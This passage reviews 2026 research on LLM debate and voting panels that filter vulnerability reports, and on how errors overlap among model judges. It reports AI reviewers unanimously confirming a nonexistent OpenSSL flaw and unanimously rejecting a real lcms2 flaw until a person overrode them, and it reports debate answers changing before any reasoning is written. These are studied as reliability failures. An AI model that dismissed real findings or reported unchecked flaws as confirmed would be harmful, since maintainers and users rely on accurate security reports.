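Going from one round of debate to three raised the false-positive rate from 47.1% to 56.1% and recall from 57.5% to 63.2%. The security researcher dropped some allegations after hearing the replies, but the skeptic conceded faster, going from 1.7 concessions per refutation in the first round to 3 in the third. A designer who adds rounds to make the filter stricter should check which side is conceding more.

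### TitanCA: the trial as a third step

Three of VulTrial's roles were limited to the single function in front of them, plus one another's arguments, and they had to judge every function in the test. In practice a cheaper tool can go first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe a pipeline by an overlapping team at Singapore Management University and the government agency GovTech, which checks code as developers submit it:

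1. A matcher compares each function with a database of known flawed ones, and a model confirms that the resemblance is more than superficial. Functions that it flags skip the remaining steps.
2. A filter, which is a model trained to give sound reasons for its verdicts, screens the rest. Functions that it considers safe leave the pipeline.
3. VulTrial tries whatever is left.
4. An adapter retrains the detection models on false positives from a particular organisation. The team leaves this step out when it scans public code.

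By March 2026 the team had analysed code from more than 127,000 public repositories and found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the projects' developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 118 had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. About 35% were of critical severity.

These totals show that the pipeline finds real flaws, but not how well the trial filters reports. The matcher's hits never go to trial, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 203 came from each step. They also don't say how many reports turned out to be wrong, so precision can't be calculated.

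The filter may well remove more false positives than VulTrial. It computes a confidence score from the probability the model assigns to its reasoning when that reasoning opens with "vulnerable" rather than "safe", and flags a function only if the score is above a set threshold. On a balanced test, this cut the false-positive rate from 28% to 20% while recall stayed above 77%. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by about 3.9, compared with 1.14 for VulTrial with GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different data, and PrimeVul is probably the harder dataset.

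In an early attempt, Zhang and colleagues trained a single model to do the whole job. It had reasonable recall but produced more false positives than they could manage. They later ran the filter and the trial side by side, but found this wasteful because each trial takes several model calls. Putting the filter first substantially cut the cost per function.

Their experience also led the team to report F0.3, a score that combines precision P and recall R as 1.09PR / (0.09P + R), because developers who get too many false warnings start ignoring all of them. Under the more common F1 score, a tool with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64, the same as a tool with 50% precision and 90% recall. Under F0.3, the first tool scores 0.84 and the second 0.52. A debate that deletes some real findings along with many false ones will look better on F0.3, so choosing a score partly means deciding how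 many missed flaws are acceptable.

### MDASH: debate followed by proof

Unlike VulTrial, Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, also tries to trigger the flaws it flags. *Defense at AI speed*, Microsoft's May 2026 announcement, describes more than 100 specialised agents working in five stages. The first stage maps the code and the places an attacker could reach. In the second, auditor agents flag possible flaws. In the third, other agents argue for and against each flag, debating whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. The fourth merges duplicates. The last builds an input meant to trigger the flaw and runs it, where the type of flaw allows this.

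The agents use different models. A leading model does the heaviest reasoning, smaller and cheaper ones handle much of the debating, and a second leading model serves as an independent counterpoint. Microsoft treats a flag as more credible if a debater tries to refute it and fails. Using separate models is meant to guard against an error that every copy of one model would make, as when every reviewer accepted the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw. Microsoft does not say who decides the outcome of the debate, or by what standard.

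Microsoft tested MDASH on a driver that has 21 planted flaws and that the company uses in job interviews. The code had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. In the one run reported, MDASH found all 21 flaws with no false positives.

That result is for the whole pipeline. Microsoft doesn't report how many flags the auditors raised, how many the debate dismissed, or how many the final proof stage removed because nothing could trigger them. The auditors might have flagged only the 21 real flaws, leaving no false flags for the debate to dismiss, or the debate might have passed dozens of false flags that the proof stage then removed. Rerunning the pipeline on the driver without the debate would distinguish these cases.

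The sample is also small. A system that finds each flaw with 87% probability would still find all 21 about one time in twenty.

Microsoft's other tests measure recall. MDASH rediscovered 96% of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all 7 in another. It also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a system receives vulnerable code and a general description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. All 1,507 CyberGym tasks contain a real flaw, so the benchmark can show when a debate dismisses a real flaw but not whether it filters out false alarms.

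In June 2026 Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reported a CyberGym score of 96.5% for a rebuilt version and sorted the 52 failures by stage. The auditors missed 8 flaws, the debate wrongly dismissed 10 as false positives, and the proof stage failed to trigger 34.

If the other 1,499 real flaws reached the debate, it dismissed at least 0.7% of them. The true figure may be higher, because the score counts any crash as a success, so a run could succeed by triggering a different flaw after the debate had dismissed the intended one. Even so, the loss is small, and much smaller than that of VulTrial's skeptic. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how well the debate works as a filter without knowing how many false flags it removed.

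The proof stage accounted for more than three times as many failures as the debate. Running code is stronger evidence than an argument, but a failed attempt to trigger a flaw doesn't show that the flaw is absent. Some attempts failed because the program accepts only files with a complex structure, and others because the program took too long to build. A scanner that reported only proven flaws would have very few false positives, but it would miss any flaw its proof stage couldn't reproduce.

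Microsoft blames some of the wrongful dismissals on vague flags. In one case an auditor correctly suspected that a program would use memory after releasing it, but wrote only that there was a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released it. The debaters found no way this could happen and dismissed the flag. When Microsoft repeated the 52 failed tasks with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the line that releases the memory, so the debaters had a specific claim to check. The newer models solved 19 of the 52 tasks, which Microsoft attributes mainly to more precise flags. A better detector can therefore improve a debate's results even if the debate procedure stays the same.

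### Claude Security: verification by vote

Anthropic sells a scanner called Claude Security to business customers and also offers a version that runs inside Claude Code, its programming tool. The scanner's product page, *Claude Security*, describes a check in which Claude re-examines each result "to prove or disprove it", filters out false positives, and rates severity and confidence. In a newer version of the page, Anthropic calls this step "adversarial verification" and says every finding goes through it. Neither version describes a three-role debate, in which an advocate and a skeptic answer each other before a judge.

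nikiforovall.blog (2026), a developer's blog, describes how the Claude Code version worked in July 2026. Three verifiers examined each finding separately, without seeing each other's votes. One checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw, another assessed what damage it could do, and the third checked whether existing defences already blocked it. Their instructions were to assume a false positive unless they could trace a complete attack path and cite the file and line for each step. An ordinary program then counted the votes, and a finding needed two out of three.

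At the highest effort setting, a finding that got only two votes went to a new panel of three, and one more agent looked for the strongest reason to call each surviving finding false. Anthropic has since revised the software, but according to its current documentation, independent verifiers still review findings before they enter the report.

A vote has a clear advantage over VulTrial's arrangement because the verifiers can't sway one another through repeated argument. Suppose each verifier upholds 90% of true flags and 20% of false ones. If their errors were independent, the two-out-of-three rule would uphold 97% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Copies of one model often make the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller, though giving each verifier a different question should help.

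The July version dropped a finding if one of the three verifiers failed to return an answer, even if the other two had upheld it.

Claude Code's simpler `/security-review` command uses a confidence threshold. It sends each finding to a separate instance and drops any that score below 8. According to nikiforovall.blog, this also deletes real flaws, since a finding with a score of 7 is dropped even if the checker rated it likely to be real. How well the cut-off works depends on how well the scores are calibrated, and Anthropic has published no figures on how often findings with a given score turn out to be right. Reports from the Claude Code version include a confidence rating, but the fields listed in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a support page for the hosted product, include severity but not confidence.

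Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for Claude Security. The closest figure comes from its separate programme for finding flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had collected 37,966 candidate flaws from Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

The rate is high, and people outside the company did the checking. But the firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and the programme prioritises those of high or critical severity, so the rest may be less reliable. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Without a count of the flags that Claude discarded first, readers can't tell what any checking stage contributed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made a similar objection to Anthropic's earlier figures for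 its Mythos model, arguing that outsiders can't tell whether the published successes are typical without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

### A preregistered test of a checking stage

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports an experiment that turned the check off and counted what changed. The study tests a single verifier, with no opposing roles. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 looks for flaws in a deliberately vulnerable practice website. The verifier, a second model, compares each proposed finding with the recorded evidence, and ordinary code enforces its verdict. Moutesidis fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before the first run.

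Ten runs used the checking stage and ten did not. The median run with the check dismissed two findings before reporting and had a precision of 0.471, compared with no dismissals and a precision of 0.353 without it. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the two groups overlapped, with a precision of 0.294 for the worst run with the check and 0.476 for the best run without it. Recall against a list of known flaws did not differ significantly, though the study was too small to rule out a difference.

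The checking stage consists of the model verifier and fixed rules about which verdicts to accept and how severe a finding may be. A second experiment of 40 runs, on this site and another, switched each part on and off separately.

| Parts in use | Median precision, first site | Real findings kept | False findings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.400 | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| Fixed rules only | 0.312 | 100% | 0% |
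| Verifier only | 0.444 | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| Both | 0.500 | 93.8% | 22.6% |

The fixed rules dismissed no findings in any of the 40 runs. The few dismissals in the first row came from simple text filters that were always on. The verifier's verdicts accounted for 29 dismissals.

The full design kept 76 of 81 real findings. Moutesidis had set a stricter standard in advance, requiring 95% confidence that the design keeps at least 90% of real findings. The data supported only 87.5%, so the design failed. It lost five findings and would have passed if it had lost only three.

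The published rates also imply that the full design dismissed 14 false findings and let 48 through, so about one in four of its dismissals was a mistake. Precision over both sites rose only from 57% to 61%. This means the odds that a finding was real rose by a factor of about 1.2, close to the effect of VulTrial's skeptic. The models and evidence differed too much for this comparison to show whether a debate works better than a lone verifier. In the earlier example of 585 flags, a check that raised the odds by the same factor would raise precision from 15.4% to only about 18%.

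All of the precision figures depend on other Claude models, which judged whether each finding was real without being shown which version had produced it. These models might make the same mistakes as the verifier. Moutesidis has kept the same material for a human reviewer, whose results are not yet available.

At least one of the five losses had a cause that is easy to fix. The agent had taken over an account on the practice site, but a privacy filter had blanked out the part of the record that proved it. The verifier required a word-for-word quotation, found none, and rejected the finding. MDASH's debaters similarly made mistakes when the auditor's description was too vague. Anthropic warns that its triage tool, which checks findings from other scanners, is more likely to reject a real finding if it is described in only a few words. In all of these cases, the checker correctly judged that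 its evidence was weak. Sending such flags back to the detector for more detail, instead of dismissing them, might keep some real findings from being rejected.

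## A security flaw that did not exist: unanimous error among reviewers

The checkers in those cases had too little evidence. Reviewers can also be wrong when they have all the source code and agree completely. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, which one person ran with teams of language-model agents. One target was OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of internet software relies on. Ten agents reviewed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist, and all ten confirmed it.

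### Ten reviewers and one test

The finding concerned CMS, a format for encrypted messages such as secure email. The agents reported a "Bleichenbacher padding oracle", meaning that an attacker could send a program many altered copies of an encrypted message and work out the secret inside from how the program rejected them.

The sender of a CMS message encrypts the text with a single-use key, pads that key in a fixed layout, and encrypts the padded key for the recipient. An attacker captures the encrypted key and sends altered copies of it to the recipient's program. *Preventing the Million Message Attack on Cryptographic Message Syntax* (Rescorla, 2002) explains that about one altered copy in 65,000 happens to decrypt to something with the right layout. If the program's responses reveal which copies these are, the attacker can recover the key with roughly a million messages. The attack fails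 if the program responds to every bad copy in the same way.

The first OpenSSL campaign used more than 80 agents. Ten of them, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, examined this finding and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10. All ten assumed that a copy of the message with valid padding would give the program the real key, so the attacker could tell valid padding from bad. But only the original message yields the real key. An altered copy with valid padding produces a wrong key, and the message then fails its integrity check, just as it does when the padding is bad.

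Another instance of the model, with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker could not tell them apart. Agarwal sometimes writes that all 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but in the detailed account ten confirmed it.

Careful reading could also have exposed the error. Rescorla's memo, then 24 years old, lists the case the agents overlooked, valid padding with a wrong key. Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from work on the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about the text because there was nothing to run. They kept reasoning about OpenSSL when they could have tested it.

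In June 2026 OpenSSL (2026) disclosed a real Bleichenbacher oracle in its CMS decryption, which Alex Gaynor of Anthropic had reported on 16 April. It affects applications that don't specify the recipient's certificate, because OpenSSL then tries every encrypted key in the message. An attacker can put a genuine key first and an altered one after it. Presumably the message still opens if the altered key is badly padded, because the genuine key stays in place, but fails if the altered key is well padded, because it replaces the genuine one. A variant affects applications that do specify a certificate, but only if the attacker can see both the error code and the decrypted output. OpenSSL rated the flaw as low severity because it knew of no application that would let a remote attacker use either attack.

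Agarwal doesn't say whether the ten reviewers' claim extended to these situations. A test on ordinary messages with a single encrypted key would have missed the situation with two keys. The test refuted the specific claim, but it doesn't prove that the module had no such flaw.

### A real flaw that every reviewer rejected

The opposite error occurred with lcms2, a library that converts colours for PDF viewers, Java and other software. One of its functions calculates the size of a colour table by multiplying the table's dimensions. The function stores the result in a 32-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2³² (about 4.29 billion), and checks for this only after multiplying.

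*A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example with dimensions of 61, 7, 161, 245 and 255. Their product is 4,294,968,825, which is 1,529 more than 2³², so the function returns 1,529. The library then reserves 9,174 bytes for a table that should have more than four billion entries, and crashes when it reads past the end.

The reviewing agents unanimously rejected this finding ("DO NOT FILE"). They believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB to trigger the crash and had no plausible way to deliver one. Agarwal overrode them. Another agent, assigned to search possible table dimensions, found a 4.8 KB trigger, and Agarwal later crashed several standard Linux programs with a 992-byte PDF. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254. According to Agarwal's follow-up message to a security mailing list (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database rescored it from 4.0 to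 7.5 (high severity).

The lcms2 maintainer had already corrected the code in February and March but did not release the correction until 24 April. Agarwal filed a report in April, before the release, and the maintainer closed it without engaging. The project soon stated in its policy that it deletes security advisories unchecked because of the volume of spam, as Sam James (2026) pointed out on the same mailing list. False positives can therefore lead maintainers to ignore real findings too.

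In both cases the reviewers shared a premise that none of them had tested. The OpenSSL reviewers assumed that valid padding yields the real key, and the lcms2 reviewers assumed that 174 MB was the minimum. Adding reviewers does little good when they all accept the same premise. Suppose ten reviewers each uphold 90% of true flags and 20% of false ones, as in the earlier voting example. If they judged independently, their unanimous support would multiply the odds that a flag is right by 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. If they all made the same errors, it would multiply the odds by only 4.5, the same as one reviewer's support.

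Agarwal attributes the agreement to shared training data and concludes that unanimity shouldn't raise confidence by itself. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the paper documents a handful of unanimous errors but doesn't report how often unanimous verdicts were right.

### Separate arguments, an outside critic and a compulsory test

After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test and gradually settled on four stages. The paper's "creative" agents are advocates and its "adversarial" agents are skeptics.

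| Stage | Who takes part | What they work from |
|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate, two skeptics | The skeptics see only the claim |
| B | Two advocates, three skeptics | One skeptic sees a full summary of the case, one sees only the claim, and a more capable model sees selected parts |
| C | Agents that run a practical test and reassess severity | The software itself, on a rented machine if necessary |
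| D | At least one critic from another model family | A short summary and the places in the code where an attack would begin |

The two sides work in parallel and never answer each other, so the debate is looser than in the courtroom-style scanners. An orchestrating agent compares their arguments. A flag passes Stage A only if the advocate describes a plausible attack and neither skeptic refutes it from the code.

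Giving every skeptic a veto is a strict rule. If each skeptic wrongly refuted 10% of real flaws, independently of the others, 81% of real flaws would pass two skeptics. If Stage B applied the same rule, only 59% would pass all five.

Agarwal withholds the advocate's reasoning so that the skeptics don't adopt its framing. A campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, gives some support for this choice. Three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order, and a skeptic with a fresh context noticed it. But that skeptic was also a more capable model, so either difference could explain why it noticed the mistake.

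The experimental evidence has weakened since Agarwal cited it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and asked models to find them. The first version of the paper reported that models did clearly better when reviewing in a fresh session than in the session that had produced the work. The updated version averages three runs and reports F1 scores of 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

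A comparison closer to Agarwal's design is with a separate reviewer that did receive the context, which scored 23.8%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Withholding context may therefore help, but Song's reviewers were looking for errors in finished work, and none of them was given an advocate's argument to resist.

The case for keeping the exchange short is stronger. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song, in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%. VulTrial's false-positive rate also rose when its debate went from one round to three.

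Stage C would have stopped the OpenSSL claim. A flag with strong arguments can go on to Stage D with a warning even if no test has succeeded, but Agarwal's rules forbid reporting it to the software's developers until a test confirms it. The agents also reassess severity at this stage, and they lowered it in eight of nine measured cases.

Tests can also mislead. One wolfSSL test appeared to confirm a leak of secret data, but it had detected its own calculation, not anything the library did. *AnyPoC* (2026), a system that writes and checks such tests, uses a separate checker to guard against false confirmations. The checker first works out what observable sign the flaw should produce, such as a particular crash. It then copies the test into a clean workspace and reruns it, with instructions to rely on its own results over the evidence supplied with the test. Later, it rejects tests that depend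 on unrealistic settings. Rerunning the faulty wolfSSL test would only have repeated the false result, so the checker also has to examine what the test measures.

The critic in Stage D comes from another model family, for the same reason that MDASH uses separate models. In a campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, OpenAI's Codex reviewed 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved. It found mistakes in three of the fixes and also found three bugs that the agents had missed.

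Across all the campaigns, the critic rejected about five flags, which Agarwal puts at 3% of all rejections. This share understates the critic's value, because it saw only flags that had passed the earlier stages. If about 36 flags survived to the end, the critic rejected roughly five of the 41 it saw, or one in eight. Agarwal counts all five as false positives that would otherwise have moved towards disclosure.

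### What the rejection rate measures

Agarwal's agents rejected about 135 of some 171 candidate flaws, or 79%. Most of the campaigns took place while the rules were still changing. In the two that followed the settled protocol, on lcms2 and wolfSSL, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%.

Neither figure measures the false-positive rate or the number of false positives the method removed. Nobody independently checked most of the 135 rejected candidates, so some may be real flaws. If one in ten of the 135 were real, the pipeline would have discarded about 14 real flaws. That would be more than a quarter of the real flaws among all the candidates, even if all 36 survivors were real.

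The lcms2 case shows that this risk is real, since the wrongful rejection occurred in one of the two campaigns that used the settled protocol. *Refute-or-Promote* has several mechanisms for rejecting flags but relies on a person to rescue those it wrongly rejects. Agarwal suggests adding an agent with a fresh context to argue for a finding that every reviewer has rejected, but has not tested the idea.

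Other research suggests that models often wrongly reject detections when they make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) studied warnings from a conventional program analyser. Letting a language model decide which warnings to keep often removed more false alarms, but every model tested also discarded confirmed bugs. The paper's system instead uses the model to reconstruct missing context as code that others can inspect, and leaves the final decision to the analyser.

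Precision among the survivors is also uncertain, because the status of many of them is unclear. Agarwal lists more than 36 results, which looks like the number of surviving candidates, but the list includes defects in the C++ standard and in compilers that were not among the 171. By then, outsiders had accepted security results in the form of four CVEs and eight merged fixes, two of them with a disputed status.

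The breakdown by stage is even rougher. Agarwal assigned rejections to the four stages after the fact, and no second person checked the assignments. By these assignments, Stage A rejected 63% of the candidates and Stage B rejected 42% of the rest. Those two stages alone would account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, but the critic is also credited with five. Agarwal notes that some campaigns added new candidates partway through, which may explain the mismatch.

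There was also no ablation, so it is unknown how much each of the skeptics, the withheld reasoning, the critic and the test contributed. One person chose the targets, wrote the prompts and learned from each failure. The choice of target probably mattered a lot, since about 15 agents found two CVEs in libfuse while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

Agarwal also compares the first OpenSSL campaign, which produced no CVE, with a second that required practical tests and produced CVE-2026-34183, a flaw that lets an attacker exhaust a server's memory. Agarwal writes that the second campaign began on 29 March, but OpenSSL records that Agarwal reported the flaw on 18 March. If both dates are right, the second campaign can't have found it.

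Agarwal has released the rules and plans to publish some of the logs for individual candidates once the remaining flaws are public. Others could then use the logs to retest a random sample of the rejected candidates and estimate how many were real.

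## One model in every role: how errors overlap

The ten OpenSSL reviewers all made the same mistake, but one case can't show how often that happens. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Yuelyu Ji measured how often errors overlapped among three roles played by a single model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Two of the roles were wrong on almost the same set of items.

### Three roles and a fixed vote

The roles decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. If the flag is "this claim is unsupported", a false positive is a supported claim that the panel rejects. The skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps, so it argues for the flag. The advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences as support, so it argues against the flag. This reverses the usual positions of the two roles. A third role, the domain expert, checks whether the evidence covers every name, quantity and relation in the claim.

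Each role first gives a verdict, a confidence and its reasons without seeing the others. In the second round, it reads the first-round arguments and may change its verdict. A fixed rule, rather than a judge model, then takes the verdict that at least two roles share. The skeptic's veto applies only when no two roles agree, for instance because one abstained, so the skeptic can't stop an unsupported claim that the advocate and the domain expert both accept.

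Ji ran the panel on 1,950 items from six public benchmarks, using all six speaking orders for each item. Half the items were supported and half were not. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Single judge | Panel | Change in points | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | 58.4% → 76.4% | 95% → 94% |
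| Composed (four claims joined into one) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | 0.2% → 3.8% | 97% → 97% |
| RAGTruth (answers written from retrieved documents) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | 83.7% → 76.9% | 44% → 55% |
| HaluEval (invented answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | 84.1% → 86.5% | 81% → 79% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims and their sources) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | 87.5% → 79.5% | 78% → 82% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | 70.0% → 62.9% | 93% → 91% |

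The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other three changes could be. The Composed result is still poor. The panel accepted only 3.8% of the supported items there, which are those whose four claims are all supported. Nearly all the rest became false positives or abstentions, which Ji scores as errors.

Ji calls it the study's largest limitation that the single judge, GPT-5 mini, was a different model from the one in the panel, so the panel's gain may come from the model and not from the debate. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the benchmarks, the panel scored lower than the judge on all three, and on VitaminC it went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. But the published differences imply that the panel's own scores also changed, from 80.9% to 71.1% on WiCE, and the paper doesn't explain why,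 so this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate either.

### A moved boundary

A panel that flags more claims will catch more unsupported ones even if it has learned nothing about them. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the readiness to flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the share of real instances that a judge flags and FA is its false-positive rate:

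- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A higher d′ means the judge distinguishes better, and a lower c means it flags more readily. Useful new evidence should raise d′, whereas moving the boundary changes only c.

On RAGTruth, the panel caught 55% of unsupported claims, compared with 44% for the single judge, but its error rate on supported claims was also higher, at 23% compared with 16%. These rates give a d′ of 0.83 for the single judge and 0.85 for the panel, while c falls from 0.57 to 0.31, so almost all of the change came from the panel flagging claims more readily. With the panel, d′ fell from 1.97 to 1.66 on SciFact but rose from 1.88 to 2.29 on VitaminC, although a better model could produce the VitaminC gain without any debate. All these values are approximate because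 Ji's scoring treats an abstention as an error on either kind of claim.

Ji concludes that the debate mostly recalibrated existing judgments. As further evidence, Ji cites a test that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how far each second-round argument departed from the first-round material. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means that nothing was new. This measure can miss a short but decisive point, such as a corrected date. The exchange still helped on WiCE, where roles that could read the full history of the previous round reached 83.6% accuracy, against 78.8% when Ji hid it.

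The speaking order also affected the verdicts, though it adds no evidence. Panels leaned towards "unsupported" when the skeptic spoke first and the other way when the advocate did. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order.

Ji then tried to repair the panel by having a model rewrite the roles' instructions. None of the seven rewrites changed the results much on 120 new items. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by correcting seven items, all of which the original panel had abstained on. Another 49 items stayed wrong under the original instructions and every rewrite. Of these, 40 were supported claims that the panel called unsupported. Half of the 120 items were supported, so the panel got at least two-thirds of the supported claims wrong under every version of the instructions.

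The panel's stated confidence was little help in finding the errors. Ji measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The panel's roles scored 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7, so a high confidence threshold would have kept many wrong verdicts.

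Extra text can shift a model's decision boundary substantially even when the evidence stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see the reviews that exposed the error. Only the labels on the reviews and an account of how carefully an assistant had checked its recommendation varied. The models caught nearly every planted error in all conditions, but the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% with the most detailed one.

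The account always defended the recommendation, yet a longer account raised this model's suspicion of it. Labelling each review with its restaurant removed much of the effect, and length hardly affected the two frontier models in the test. A designer can't assume that longer arguments from a role will move the verdict towards the side it argues for.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of shared error is φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, in this case "this role is wrong" and "that role is wrong". If the roles are wrong with probabilities p and q, then

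P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With φ = 0 the errors are independent. With φ = 1 the two roles are wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose each role is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, two roles would both be wrong on 4% of items. Across the six benchmarks, Ji measured a φ of 0.516 between the skeptic and the advocate, which raises the figure to about 12%. Between the advocate and the domain expert, φ was 0.858, which raises it to about 18%. At that level, the domain expert has an 89% chance of being wrong when the advocate is wrong.

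The overlap varied by benchmark. The skeptic and the advocate made nearly identical errors on Composed (0.983) but fairly distinct ones on WiCE (0.288). On WiCE, the skeptic was therefore the role most likely to be right when the others were wrong. But the advocate and the domain expert still made very similar errors there (0.927), and the voting rule lets two roles overrule the third. A rule that gives more weight to the most independent role might do better, though Ji didn't test one.

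φ needs some care in both directions. Imagine one reviewer that flags everything and another that flags nothing. They never err on the same item, so φ is −1, yet neither has read the evidence. Giving roles opposite instructions can lower φ in the same way, by pushing their boundaries apart. A high φ doesn't prove that the roles share a false belief either, because some items are hard for any reader.

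A group of n reviewers with an average pairwise φ provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent reviewers. Ji's three pairs of roles have an average φ of 0.67, so the three roles are equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving each role a different model may not remove the overlap, because different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On that leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of more accurate models agreed on a wrong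 answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

This rate isn't φ, and it doesn't carry over directly to checking flags, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match. But Kim and colleagues provide evidence that models tend toward the same wrong ideas, which hard questions alone wouldn't explain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. However, the three pairs with the highest φ were all from different families, and the highest was 0.603, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

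The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 people chose. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

How much a second model family helps depends on what it replaces. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a small gap between different models from one family and models from different families (0.528 against 0.459 on a mixed set of questions, and 0.402 against 0.380 on a harder one). The gap was much larger between repeated answers from a single model, which had a φ of 0.80, and answers from different models of similar accuracy, which had a φ of 0.42.

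At a 20% error rate, those two values mean that both answers are wrong on 17% and 11% of items, respectively. A second answer from the same model would be right on about 16% of the items that the first got wrong, while an equally good different model would be right on about 46%. The different model would therefore have a substantial advantage as a reviewer, which fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that checkers from another family help most.

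The advantage shrinks when the answers are combined by voting. In Chen's matched comparison, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. When the models differed in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model alone, because the weaker models outvoted it. A second model family is therefore most useful if it is about as capable as the first.

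Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a large panel fails on the same problem. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. When every model fails on a problem, no method of choosing among their answers can yield a correct one.

Model family is an imperfect guide to how much two models differ. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compared how models hedge their statements in a discussion. Models with the same Llama base but different later training differed more than models from different families did. The comparison covered style, not accuracy, so a designer would still have to measure φ on the task itself.

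### Same-model and mixed panels

Most of these correlations come from models that never saw one another's answers. Debate can increase the overlap. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between three copies of the same model, for each of three small open models. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without reading one another's. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the three together were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

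After three rounds, debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by about one point for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control.

Batra and colleagues also stopped the models right after they had read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. Of the answers that would change during debate, 49% to 65% had already switched to the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. In these models, the reasons in a debate transcript therefore often come after the change of answer they appear to explain.

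Agents that start out disagreeing can also end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they had unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%).

The strongest evidence that debate between copies of one model can help comes from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), which recorded 6,925 debates, each between three copies of one of 14 models. Debate overturned a correct initial majority in 251 cases and corrected the initial vote in 804, a net gain of 553 correct answers, or 8% of all debates.

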